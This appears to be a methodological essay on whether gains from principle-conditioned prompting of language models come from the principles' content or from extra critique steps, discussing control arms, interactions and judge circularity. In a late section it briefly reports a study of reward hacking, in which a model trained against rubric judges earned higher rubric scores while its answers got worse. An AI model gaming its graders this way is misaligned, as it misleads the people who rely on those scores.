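# Whether gains from principle-conditioned prompting come from the principles or from extra reasoning

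## Principle-conditioned prompting and two explanations of its gains

Principle-conditioned prompting steers a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without retraining it. Whoever runs the model puts one or more written principles into its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A principle is any statement of how to shape an answer, whether a value, norm, rule or guideline.

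The simplest version uses one fixed list, often known as a constitution, for every question. A fixed list tends to be vague, because it has to cover everything from tax returns to bereavement, and so several research groups have built systems that choose or compose principles for the question at hand. Many of these systems also include a critique-and-revise step, a further model call or passage in which the model criticises a draft and rewrites it. Work in this area continues. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to do the criticism within a single pass, using principles that arrive only with the prompt. Across five models, the trained versions won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of pairwise comparisons against ordinary system prompting. (Because it involves training, the method is a descendant of principle-conditioned prompting and not a case of it.)

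When such a system beats a plain prompt, there are two possible explanations. The principles may have pointed the model to something it would otherwise have missed, or the extra text, extra calls and second attempt may have helped in a way they would have with almost any principle in the prompt, or none. Both explanations can be partly true, and we can't tell them apart by comparing only the plain prompt with the complete system.

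### One question through the pipeline

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a user who asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The same question can show what a full pipeline does.

The system can generate principles for each question or draw on a store that people wrote earlier. One such store is the moral graph described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). A chatbot interviews people about how to answer a contentious question and turns each person's replies into a "values card", a short list of what that person pays attention to when choosing. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another became wiser. Each link in the graph records a context, a value, and a second value that participants judged wiser in that context. In a case study with 500 Americans, the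 process produced 85 distinct values and 100 links, and a ranking algorithm picked the winning values for each context.

Next the system matches principles to the question. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote short phrases describing the moral context of the conversation, looked for similar phrases in the graph, and retrieved the values cards attached to them. For the gun question, one phrase might be "When advising someone in distress". A matched principle is one that fits the question, and retrieval precision is the share of retrieved principles that are matched. Some systems skip matching and put the whole list of principles in the prompt.

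The system then adds the selected principles to the prompt. Researchers need to check this step, since a system can select a principle that never reaches the model. Exposure refers to whether a principle's text entered the model's context. In the gun example, the prompt contains four principles, which ask for balance between cultural perspectives, clear limits on the AI's role, clarifying questions where context is missing, and brevity. The model's draft names licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows, and advises the user to check local law.

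In the last step, critique and revision, the same model rates its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. It gives the draft a 2 for considering all perspectives, which is below the threshold of 3, so it writes a critique noting that the draft did not address how much attitudes to gun ownership differ. It then writes a new answer with a passage on those differences.

It is hard to tell whether that passage came from the principle or from the critique step. Without the principle about cultural perspectives, the model would have had little reason to mention them in its critique. But the principle was already in the prompt when the model wrote its draft, and the draft did not mention them.

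### What each stage adds besides the principle

Every stage of the pipeline brings in something that could improve an answer by itself.

| Stage | What it adds besides the principle |
|---|---|
| Generating principles | Model calls and output tokens (the word fragments a model produces); an analysis of the question before any answer; sometimes a second model |
| Matching | Another call, and a restatement of what the question is about |
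| Prompting | A longer prompt with more instructions |
| Critique and revision | More calls and output tokens, a second attempt, and sometimes a second model |

These additions can be large. Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, have a separate critic model score the freshly written principles, with up to four rounds of refinement, before the first model starts on its answer. In one of the tests by Bell and colleagues, average token use went from 742 for a prompt with principles to 3,717 for the full procedure. A compute-matched baseline deals with part of this problem, by giving the comparison arm the same number of tokens, calls or attempts as the method under test. (An arm is one of the conditions an experiment compares.)

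The moral graph paper compares two chatbot dialogues about a child who refuses prescribed medication. In one, GPT-4 retrieves values cards, reasons about which of their points apply, and then answers. In the other, Claude 2.1 picks the most relevant principle from a constitution at each turn. Klingefjord and colleagues use the pair to show how specific values cards are, and it does that well enough. But it cannot show that better values produced better answers, because the model, the principles and the steps all differ between the dialogues. Klingefjord and colleagues also did not yet know whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph.

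### Content, steps and their interaction

Some notation makes it easier to say what an experiment has measured. Write the average score of an arm as Y(*c*, *s*). The score can come from people, from an answer key or from a judge model, a language model that grades answers. The letter *s* stands for the steps, either a direct answer or critique and revision. The letter *c* stands for the principle content in the prompt:

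- none: no principle at all. Critique and revision without any external principle, repeated several times, goes by the name self-refine.
- generic: a principle meant for any question, such as "be helpful and honest".
- random: a principle drawn by lot from a pool, which may fit the question by chance.
- mismatched: a principle deliberately taken from the wrong topic or situation.
- matched: a principle that fits the particular question.
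- oracle: the principle known to be right for the question, because experts supplied it or because of how the researchers built the test.

Three quantities follow, each a difference between values of Y. Let *k* be the control, the content that the matched principle replaces.

- **Content effect**, with the steps held fixed: Y(matched, *s*) − Y(*k*, *s*), where *k* is a control principle.
- **Step effect**, with the principles held fixed: Y(*c*, critique) − Y(*c*, direct).
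- **Interaction**: [Y(matched, critique) − Y(*k*, critique)] − [Y(matched, direct) − Y(*k*, direct)].

The interaction is how much critique changes the gain from a better principle or, equivalently, how much a better principle changes the gain from critique. If it is zero, the two effects add. A random, generic or mismatched principle is a better control than no principle at all. If *k* is no principle, the difference from the matched arm mixes the effect of the principle's content with the effect of having any principle.

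Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, also treat the parts of a prompt as factors in an experiment. They divide a prompt into positions, list the texts that could fill each one, and run every combination. Even two candidate texts in each of five positions make 32 prompts. They then fit a regression with a weight for each text and for each pair of texts. The pair weights correspond to the interaction above.

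### An invented example

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Principle in the prompt | Direct answer | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 66 |
| Random | no data | 67 |
| Matched | 65 | 75 |

The complete method scores 15 points higher than a plain answer. Adding its parts one at a time shows how much each contributes. Critique without principles raises the score from 60 to 66, a gain of 6 points from critique. Adding a random principle to the critique raises the score to 67, so the presence of any principle contributes 1 point. Replacing the random principle with a matched one raises the score to 75, and this 8-point gain is the content effect.

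Suppose instead that the matched principle is added first. The score rises from 60 to 65, and critique then raises it to 75. Critique is now credited with 10 points instead of 6, and the principle with 5 instead of 9 (1 for presence and 8 for matching). The total is still 15, and neither order is wrong. Whichever component is added second gets credit for the interaction, which is (75 − 66) − (65 − 60) = 4 points with no principle as the control. The only description that avoids choosing an order is that the principle alone adds 5 points, critique alone adds 6, and combining them adds a further 4.

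No arm tested a random principle without critique, so a researcher can measure the gain from matching only for a system that revises, where it is 8 points. If the missing arm had scored 61, the gain for a system that answers directly would be 4 points.

Epidemiologists had the same difficulty when they tried to assign each cause of a disease its share of cases. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) starts from the fall in disease when one risk factor is removed after others. A better diet, for example, prevents some of the strokes that lower blood pressure would have prevented, so the share assigned to blood pressure depends on whether diet is improved first. Changing the order changes the individual shares but not their sum. A common remedy is to average each share over all possible orders, which in the invented example gives 8 points to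 critique and 7 to the matched principle.

*Attributing effects to interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) shows that when two exposures are independent, the total effect of one splits into a conditional effect and a part due to interaction. If a researcher gave the matched principle to a random half of the questions, critique would add 8 points on average, which is the 6 it adds without a principle plus half of the 4-point interaction. An operator with a particular system needs the effect for that system rather than the average. The matched principle adds 9 points over no principle if the system already runs critique, and 5 if it can only answer directly.

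Published experiments often add parts in a single order. *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* (2026) does this with an agent that learns principles from past attempts at science tasks in a simulated world. With the model Qwen3.8-Max, retrieving raw records of earlier attempts raised the score from 48.4 to 63.7. Later in the sequence, rewriting retrieved principles as guidance for the current task raised it from 63.9 to 66.2. The rewriting therefore added 2.3 points for an agent that already drew on past experience. It might add much more, or less, for an agent that starts from 48.4, but adding parts in only one order doesn't test this.

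Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, avoided the problem by testing all 32 combinations of five prompt components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On a benchmark of questions that require facts from several sources, adding structured reasoning to a small model with tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding it to a model that already had tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since none of the 20 largest reversals is statistically significant after correction for the 325 comparisons Liu made. A formula that gives each component the same contribution in every combination accounts for about 92 per cent of the variation among the 32 scores, so the effects in this experiment were mostly additive, although the order in which components are added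 can matter a great deal in principle.

Chance is a problem for all these splits because interactions are harder to measure than headline gains. On 100 right-or-wrong questions with about 65 per cent correct, one arm's score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The standard error is nearly 7 points for the difference between two independent arms, and about 9.5 for an interaction, which combines four arms. For an interaction of 4 points to be two standard errors from zero, each arm would need roughly 2,300 questions. Using the same questions in every arm usually reduces that number.

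### Why the split matters

Collecting values and matching them to conversations takes work. In the moral graph study, participants spent a median of 15 minutes each, and the interviews used about 35,000 tokens per person. A system built on the graph must then recognise the context of every conversation and retrieve the right values card. If a random principle with the same critique scored nearly as well, this work would explain little of the gain, and an operator who cared only about the score could drop the values and keep the second attempt. If the content of the principles has a large effect, spending should go towards improving the principles and the matching, and more rounds of critique may be a waste.

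Some reasons to elicit values have nothing to do with scores. Klingefjord and colleagues want the public to be able to trace an answer to the value behind it and see that people like themselves put that value there. This aim also depends on the content effect, but here the card's content must change the answers, not only their scores. If a model gives much the same answer whichever card it receives, the card attached to the answer does not explain it.

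## Random, irrelevant, generic and mismatched principles as controls

The measured effect of a principle's content depends on which control replaces the matched principle. A matched principle gives advice, which is what people usually mean when they credit the principle, but it also makes the prompt longer and adds a format, some moral vocabulary and a cue to take care. Each control keeps some of these features and removes others.

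### One question under seven controls

Suppose a user asks, "My father has early dementia and insists on driving. Should I take away his keys?" A matched principle might read, "When someone's choice may endanger others, first establish how serious the danger is. If it is serious, protect the others even against that person's wishes; otherwise, leave the choice with that person."

| Control | What replaces the principle | What it keeps | What it removes |
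|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | Nothing | The question and the steps | Everything the principle added |
| Neutral text | 35 words on how ocean currents carry heat | Length | Moral vocabulary, the cue to take care, the advice |
| Generic | "Be helpful, honest and considerate", and more in that vein | Format, moral vocabulary, the cue to take care | Advice specific to the question |
| Random | A draw from the system's pool, such as "Say plainly what you do not know, and suggest who could find out" | Format, moral vocabulary, the cue to take care | The deliberate choice of a principle that fits |
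| Mismatched | A principle about sharing credit with co-authors | Format, moral vocabulary, the cue to take care | Any fit with the question |
| Sentence-shuffled | The same three sentences, last one first | Every word, the length and the topic | The order, and the links between sentences |
| Opposed | "When someone's choice may endanger others, leave the choice with that person, however serious the danger" | Format, topic, moral vocabulary | The direction of the advice |

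Generic, random, mismatched and opposed texts match the length of the original principles only if the researcher writes or selects them to do so. Two arms tie when the interval around their difference is narrow and includes zero. If the interval includes zero but is wide, the experiment was too small to show whether the arms differ.

### No principle and neutral text

If the control prompt contains no principle, a higher score for the matched arm could come from the advice, the extra length or the reminder that the question has a moral side. A tie is also ambiguous, because the benefit of good advice and the distraction of an extra paragraph could cancel out.

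Replacing the principle with neutral text of the same length tests whether the added length alone explains the gain. If 35 words on ocean currents help as much as the principle does, the principle's advice probably isn't the reason for the gain. If the principle scores higher, its wording mattered in some way, though perhaps only by making the model treat the question as a moral one.

Neutral text also changes what models do. *The Quine Test* (2026) measured how closely a model's answers matched its usual ones after it read various passages. Agreement was 0.979 with no passage, 0.954 after a passage on ocean currents, 0.943 after one on everyday scenes, and 0.918 after the model's own description of itself. A researcher who compared the self-description only with no passage would attribute the whole fall of 0.061 to it. Its effect is 0.036 when compared with the ocean passage and 0.025 when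 compared with the everyday scenes, so it makes sense to use several neutral passages.

A researcher can also test a neutral passage before using it as a control. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places a morally irrelevant passage before a scenario and has the model choose between two actions. A passage that changes the model's choices is a poor control for a moral principle.

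A passage about the sea also differs from a principle in that it isn't an instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) dealt with this in a test of a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. The control was a placeholder reminder of about the same length, which for some of the tasks asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice. Both reminders affected internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the real one substantially increased features related to analytical and causal reasoning. (Even this placeholder isn't empty, since considering both groups is sensible advice.)

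Even when prompts are matched, a principle that lists several considerations will tend to make the answer longer, and some judges prefer longer answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) controls for a similar problem. One arm requests citations, and another requests at least three substantive paragraphs without mentioning sources, which separates the effect of requesting citations from the effect of a longer answer. An arm that requests a longer answer without giving a principle would similarly separate the effect of the principle from the effect of length.

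### Generic principles

If the matched arm beats the generic arm, specific advice helped beyond a general reminder to behave well. If they tie, either the general reminder was enough or the model already knew the specific advice. Zhan and colleagues include a generic-principle arm in SPRI. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) included one in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* when testing a tool that drafts hazard analyses for engineers. On 20 adversarial prompts, a list of 21 specific principles raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a generic list about being helpful, harmless and honest produced no such gain. But the specific list is probably longer, so some of the gap could come from length.

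İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, matched the lengths and got a very different result. The study tested a long prompt telling a model to write code in the manner of the philosopher Karl Popper, treating each program as a conjecture and trying hard to refute it. One control kept only the prompt's Popperian headings. Another replaced the prompt with ordinary good coding advice of the same length. İşcan gave a very small model eight attempts at each of 164 problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The model solved 34.8 per cent of the problems with no added text, 56.7 per cent with either the full prompt or the headings alone, and 54.3 per cent with the ordinary advice.

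Comparing all four arms shows no measurable benefit from the procedure beneath the headings, although the first two alone would have suggested that Popperian method adds 22 points. İşcan calls the ordinary advice a placebo, but it is closer to a generic principle than to neutral text. The result therefore suggests that the Popperian procedure was no better than other sensible advice, which is a weaker claim than that the wording made no difference. İşcan also ran the four arms on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where all of them scored between 95.1 and 96.9 per cent, leaving little room for even a useful principle to produce a gain.

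### Random principles that fit by chance

The gap between the matched and random arms measures the value of choosing a principle for the question. But some random draws also fit the question. The one in the table, about admitting what you don't know, is good advice for a family that hasn't had the father's driving assessed. Let *q* be the share of random draws that fit, and suppose a fitting principle raises the score by *d* points more than one that doesn't fit. The matched arm then beats the random arm by only (1 − *q*)*d* points. If *d* is 8 and a quarter of the draws fit, the measured gap is 6 points.

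This problem is worse for systems that put several principles in the prompt. With four independent draws, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. If one good principle is enough to get the full benefit, the gap shrinks to about 2.5 points. A researcher might conclude that content hardly matters, when the control arm had good content about two-thirds of the time. Researchers can address this by having people who can't see the scores label every draw as fitting or not, and by reporting the share that fit. That share is probably high for pools of broad moral principles, because advice such as "consider who could be harmed" fits many questions.

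Random text that happens to fit the question can't explain every tie between random and relevant prompts. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) put a block of French–English vocabulary before English test questions for a small model trained on French, and found apparent gains of 5 to 9 points on three tasks. Part of the gain came from the answer template, which was in English for the plain questions and in French for the others. When every condition used the French template, relevant vocabulary added 2.33 points over no vocabulary, random unrelated vocabulary added 2.60, and tautologies added 1.60. Unrelated vocabulary has little chance of fitting the questions, so the small remaining gain almost certainly didn't come from the meaning of the words.

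### Mismatched principles that do harm

A mismatched principle removes chance fit, since sharing credit with co-authors has no bearing on the father's driving. But the model may try to apply it anyway and give a worse answer than it would have given with no principle at all. The matched arm then wins partly because the control did damage:

Y(matched) − Y(mismatched) = [Y(matched) − Y(none)] + [Y(none) − Y(mismatched)].

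The first bracket is improvement and the second is harm. Without a no-principle arm, nobody can separate them.

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the second bracket can be. It tested ten open models on 400 clinical dilemmas, with no constitution or with one of three, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Llama-3-8B scored 1.57 with no constitution, 1.67 with the American Medical Association's principles, and 1.25 with guidance from the World Health Organization. Of the 0.42 gap between the two constitutions, only 0.10 is improvement from the first, and 0.32 is harm from the second.

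The WHO constitution, which harmed one model's performance, produced the best score for eight of the ten models on the same dilemmas. If a sensible medical constitution can harm one model, researchers can't assume that an off-topic principle is harmless just because it looks irrelevant. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the prompt required a particular ethical framework, about 96 per cent of responses used it as the main one. The requirement still didn't improve performance, and combining it with structured steps made performance worse.

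Comparing a mismatched principle with no principle can hide two effects that cancel out. Suppose extra text of any kind raises the score by 3 points and wrong advice lowers it by 3. The mismatched arm then ties with the no-principle arm, and the mismatched principle appears to do nothing. An arm with neutral text would score 3 points above both, so it is worth including when an experiment relies on a mismatched control.

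İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires a method to beat first an arm with no intervention and then a placebo with the same form. The first requirement stops a method from winning only because its placebo was harmful, and the second stops it from winning because of its format. The experiment gave small models four attempts at programs they had failed to write, with information about the error. One control kept the layout of the feedback without its relevant content, and another supplied feedback from a different task. Models solved 10 of 40 hard cases with the real error information and 12 with the emptied version, so the method failed the second requirement. İşcan rightly does not take a difference of two cases as proof that the two are equivalent.

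### Shuffled and opposed principles

A shuffled version of the driving principle might open with "If it is not, leave the choice with that person", which makes little sense until the model reads the sentence about danger. A capable model can probably work out the original order. If the shuffled and matched principles perform equally well, that is weak evidence that the content doesn't matter, because the model may have recovered the advice, or the topic words may have been enough. A difference in performance would show that order and logical connection mattered. Shuffling can't test a one-sentence principle, and it tests very little when the sentences are independent rules.

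Reversing the advice is a much bigger change. If telling the model to leave the keys with the father, however serious the danger, raises the score as much as the real principle does, the gain can't depend on what the principle recommends. If the real principle scores much higher, the model is responding to the direction of the advice. But a model that follows bad advice may gain nothing from good advice, because it would have given the good answer anyway, so measuring the benefit still requires a comparison with no principle.

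Models may also refuse an opposed instruction. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, told eight models that they were a tax accountant, and then that they were one who helps clients evade taxes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the second identity, so the comparison covers only seven models. In an experiment on principles, refusals could lower or raise the opposed arm's score, depending on how the researcher grades them. İşcan's study of the Popper prompt includes an opposed version that tells the model to look for confirmation. İşcan scored this version only with a rubric and never ran the resulting programs against the tests at scale, so we don't know whether it produced worse code.

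### A comparison with equal token counts

In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared specific guidance on program verification with generic advice of exactly the same length. Each agent received one of 31 small programs in a language with altered operators, where a minus sign could mean addition, for example. The agent had to write a formal specification of the program's behavior that a proof checker would accept. Separate checks rejected specifications that left out required inputs, because an agent could otherwise pass by proving something true about an easy case.

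In the first arm, agents received the complete acceptance rules. The second arm added generic advice about planning, checking and revising. The third added specific procedures instead, such as how to derive a loop invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop). Each addition was 2,145 tokens long. Each model made one attempt per program in each arm.

| Model | Rules only | Generic advice added | Specific procedures added | Specific minus generic, percentage points (95% interval) |
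|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 | +12.9 (−6.5 to 35.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 | −6.5 (−22.6 to 9.7) |

Generic advice made almost no difference to either model, so these results show no sign that longer prompts help by themselves. The specific procedures may have helped Luna, but the evidence is thin. Luna succeeded on eight programs only with the specific procedures and on four only with the generic advice. The split among these 12 programs would have to be at least 10 to 2 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

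An earlier experiment by Zhai and colleagues found a clearer gain. With four attempts per program and three versions of the language, the procedures raised Luna's successes from 270 to 312 out of 372, or 11.3 points, with an interval from 6.2 to 16.7. But the experiment had no generic arm, and the two groups of agents ran under different loads. Luna's gain in the later controlled experiment, 12.9 points, is about the same size but comes from a twelfth as many attempts per arm. The controlled experiment therefore doesn't overturn the earlier result for Luna, but it is too small to confirm that the procedures' specific content caused the gain.

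The two texts have equal token counts under one public tokenizer, but the models' own tokenizers may split them differently. More importantly, matching the length of the prompts did not equalize the compute used. DeepSeek had a spending limit of $0.10 per attempt and reached it in 14 attempts with rules only, 14 with generic advice and 23 with the specific procedures. Its lower score with the specific procedures may partly reflect attempts that reached this limit.

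### Whether the text reached the model

All these comparisons assume that the assigned principle was in the model's context. This is easy to check when a researcher pastes a principle into every prompt, but harder when an agent chooses what to read.

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) shows how this can spoil a placebo test. It tests additions to the instruction files of the coding agent Claude Code. Some of these files are rules, which load automatically when the agent opens a matching file. Others are skills, for which the agent sees only a short description unless it opens the full text.

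Giampieri gave Cortex 20 placebo skills, with plausible advice on matters irrelevant to the project, such as which Python library to use for file paths. Cortex kept none of them, but the agent never opened any. Claude Code listed each placebo in all eight of its trial attempts, so the descriptions were in the context but the advice was not. Cortex rejected 12 placebos because the agent had not used them, and reached no verdict on the other eight because their test tasks failed every time with or without the placebo. The test therefore provides little evidence of what Cortex would do with useless advice that the agent had read.

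Seven of the 20 placebos nevertheless showed a gain, mostly from one extra success on one task. The agent had not read the advice, so these gains were very likely luck. A real benefit can also go undetected when the agent doesn't read the advice. Of four skills and rules that Giampieri knew to be useful, Cortex missed two because the agent never opened them. In an experiment on principles, a matched principle that the agent didn't read would score the same as its control and appear useless.

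Analysing only the attempts in which the agent opened the skill text can make the comparison unfair, because the agent may open it on the tasks it finds hard, or on those where it is already on the right track. Putting the text in the prompt in every arm avoids this problem.

One of Giampieri's arms did have neutral text that the agent read, made by keeping a single skill's description and replacing its body with filler. The agent opened the skill in 16 of 18 attempts and passed 2 of the 18 (11 per cent), against 70 per cent with the original text. In both successful attempts, the original text had turned up in the project's version history. The content had a very large effect, but the skill contained one project's conventions, which the model had little chance of guessing. Moral principles mostly restate ideas that appear many times in a model's training data, so there is less reason to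 expect gaps of that size. Rules for coding agents don't always produce such gaps either, and Giampieri cites an experiment in which randomly drawn rule files did as well as curated ones.

Giampieri also measured one unchanged setup twice, which few researchers do. The second measurement, in a later batch, was 3.3 percentage points lower, with an interval from −7.3 to 0.0. If one batch had been labelled "matched" and the other "random", the difference could have been mistaken for a small effect of the principles' content. Alternating the arms within one batch guards against changes in conditions over time, and repeating one arm shows roughly how much noise remains.

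### Value prompts still lack a length-matched placebo

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a model's answers under a value prompt with those under neutral text of equal length. The usual comparison is with no added text. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested six prompts built on ideas such as mindfulness and boundless care against an unmodified prompt, using 100 harmful requests, and found that most of the six significantly improved safety scores. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to a game, and 8 of 18 models deceived significantly less. Neither study tested a neutral reminder such as "Remember to read the rules carefully", which might have had some of the same effect.

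*ATLAS* (2026) does compare an informative constitution with a random control constitution, but the comparison concerns the model's internal representations.

Among behavioural studies, the one by Lopez-Sola and colleagues comes closest to including these controls. They tested a contemplative prompt and four one-sentence identities on a survey of beliefs about the world and on requests for hazardous scientific information. The contemplative prompt shifted more than half of the survey positions and improved safety. Among the identities, "You are a philosopher" shifted few positions, "You are a tax accountant" shifted more, and the tax evader shifted the most. Evidently, a job title with no moral advice in it can change what a model reports about authority or the natural world. If part of the contemplative prompt's effect is equally unrelated to its values, comparing it with an empty prompt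 would overstate their role. We can't tell from the identities how large that part is, because each is a single sentence and the contemplative prompt is 171 words. Two more 171-word prompts, one about ocean currents and one with a generic appeal to be careful and kind, would be easy to add.

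## Whether the score measures obedience to the principle or a better answer

A content effect is a difference between two scores, so its meaning depends on what the score counts. Take the father with early dementia who insists on driving, and the principle telling the model to establish how serious the danger is before deciding whose wishes prevail. Researchers could score an answer on any of three outcomes:

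- **Compliance with the stated principle.** Does the answer settle how serious the danger is before it takes a side?
- **Agreement with an independent human standard.** Do doctors or families who haven't seen the principle think the advice is good?
- **Success at a task the principle does not define.** Does the answer correctly state whether the family must report the diagnosis, according to a key compiled from local law?

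### Why content has to matter for compliance

Call the behaviour that a principle asks for B. The case for a content effect on compliance has four premises:

1. A compliance score rises when answers do B.
2. Without the principle, the model seldom does B.
3. Neutral text, an unrelated principle or another round of critique doesn't tell the model that anyone wants B, so B stays rare.
4. The model can do B, and usually does when asked.

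If all four hold, the content effect will be large whether or not B is a good idea. For example, a principle requiring every answer to end with the word "marmalade" would score very well without improving the answers.

Premise 2 fails when the model does B anyway. Premise 3 can fail for sensible principles, because a model that rereads its advice about driving may consider other road users without being told to. Premise 4 fails for models that are too weak or whose default behavior is too fixed.

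For a gain on an independent task, B must also help with the task. Let *p* be the share of answers that do B with the matched principle and *p*₀ the share with the control. Let *t*₁ be the success rate of answers that do B and *t*₀ the rate of those that don't. If the principle affects success only through B, its content effect is *p* − *p*₀ on compliance and (*p* − *p*₀)(*t*₁ − *t*₀) on the task. The effect on the task is zero when B makes no difference to success, even if compliance is perfect. The same formula works for a human standard if *t* is the chance that people approve of the answer.

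### A rule that changed the code and not the test results

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured compliance and task success in the same runs. Coding agents had to add a feature to an existing program and could build it in either of two ways, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text. Hidden tests accepted both. All the existing code used one way, and the researchers wanted the other.

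For each kind of guidance, two agents each worked on two such choices 15 times, for a total of 60 runs. A run succeeded if the code passed the tests and used the wanted form.

| Guidance | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| Code example of the wanted form | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 60 of 60 |

The agents' code passed the hidden tests in 238 of the 240 runs. The rule raised compliance from none of the runs to nearly all of them while task success stayed near 100%, as the formula predicts when *t*₁ equals *t*₀. The design guaranteed that the rule would not change task success, since the tests accepted either form. But reporting only the joint score could easily give the impression that written rules make agents better programmers.

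No arm contained an irrelevant rule of equal length. This probably matters little, because unrelated text seems unlikely to make an agent switch to the wanted form when none of the 60 unguided runs did. The written rule's advantage over the example is harder to interpret, because only the rule included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code. The advantage may come from that statement more than from putting the request in words. The examples worked in all 30 runs with gpt-6-sol but in only 8 of 30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

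The result for rules also holds outside the purpose-built program. In four open-source projects, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised joint success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120.

### What a revised skill adds

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used more controls in *Agent Skill Evolution*. They studied skills, the instruction files for coding agents that Giampieri also tested. They collected real revisions in which a maintainer had added a rule naming a command, file path or identifier, and for each rule they generated a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained the named item. Across 16 open models, replacing the old skill with the new one raised compliance by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

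A revision usually changes many lines, so Wang and colleagues built four more versions of each skill and ran them on 292 requests with four small models.

| Change to the skill | Paired difference in compliance |
|---|---|
| Add only the new rule to the old skill | About two-thirds of the full revision's effect |
| Remove only that rule from the new skill | About −0.21 |
| Add unrelated text, as long as the revision's growth, to the old skill | No detectable effect |
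| State the rule, compared with a sentence that merely names the command or path | +0.15 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.19) |

Neither longer answers nor extra reasoning explains the gain, because the models ran with their thinking modes off and their answers got slightly shorter. One rule, to run a command called "allium check", raised compliance from 0.07 to 0.99 and cut the average answer from 201 tokens to 81.

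The first two rows show that the rule's measured effect again depends on order. These four models gained about 0.4 from the full revision in the main experiment, so the rule accounts for two-thirds of that gain when added first and about half when removed last. Other new lines probably mention the same command and produce some of the same effect.

The last row is needed because the check gives credit to a model for repeating a command it has seen. Stating the rule still adds to the score beyond the effect of repetition, but only by 0.04 on requests where the old skill already contained the command. Premise 2 explains much of the pattern. For items new to the skill, compliance started at 0.05 and the revision raised it by between 0.51 and 0.66, depending on the model. For items the old skill already mentioned, compliance started at 0.61 and rose by 0.08.

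Wang and colleagues also had agents carry out 80 tasks, and had the results judged by people who didn't know which skill the agent had used. For the three agents judged, the new skill raised the rate of taking the required action by 0.18 on average and the rate of correct results by 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.17). So these rules, unlike the one about identifiers, often helped with the job itself, though some of the gain in correctness may come from other lines in the revision. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the gain in correctness was 0.06 (interval −0.06 to 0.18).

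### Circular scoring

Checking an answer against a moral principle is harder than checking a command name, so researchers usually use a judge model, and they often show it the same principles that the answering model received. The scoring is circular if they then report the result as a gain in quality. Suppose one arm answers with a matched principle, another answers with a random one, and the judge scores both against the matched principle. Only the first arm's prompt includes the scoring criterion, so its lead measures compliance, which already follows from the four premises.

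*PReMISE* (2026) treats one judge model with two different rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) as two different evaluators. On this view, "GPT-4 preferred the new method" is incomplete without the rest of the judge's prompt. The criteria given to the judge are therefore worth checking in both SPRI's scoring and Reflect. Exam questions written from the rules raise the same problem, even without a judge.

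In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, rewarding it when a judge found that its answers met the criteria in a rubric. Even with a strong judge in training, evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and their overall quality was lower. I expect a smaller gap in principle-conditioned prompting, because training pushes a model towards a score much harder than a prompt does, but answers that score higher on following the principles could still be worse overall.

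Judges also give credit to answers that merely mention the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge said an answer met a criterion and all three stronger judges said it didn't. In about 21 per cent of them, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. In another 18 per cent, the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never stated.

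A judge that isn't shown the principles is a better test of quality, though its own biases still affect the score. Running the judge both with and without the principles takes little extra work, and the gap between the two results suggests how much of the score reflects obedience to the principles.

### An answer that cites the principle and advises badly

Suppose a model gives this answer about the father's driving:

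> "Since his choice may endanger others, we should first establish how serious the danger is. Ask him to drive you around the block on Sunday. If he makes no mistakes, the danger is small and the choice is his."

The reasoning follows the principle's wording closely, but the advice is poor. The family would learn little from a short drive on familiar streets about how he would cope with a busy junction or an unexpected diversion. A better answer might never mention the principle: "Ask his doctor to arrange a driving assessment, and do the driving yourself until you have the result."

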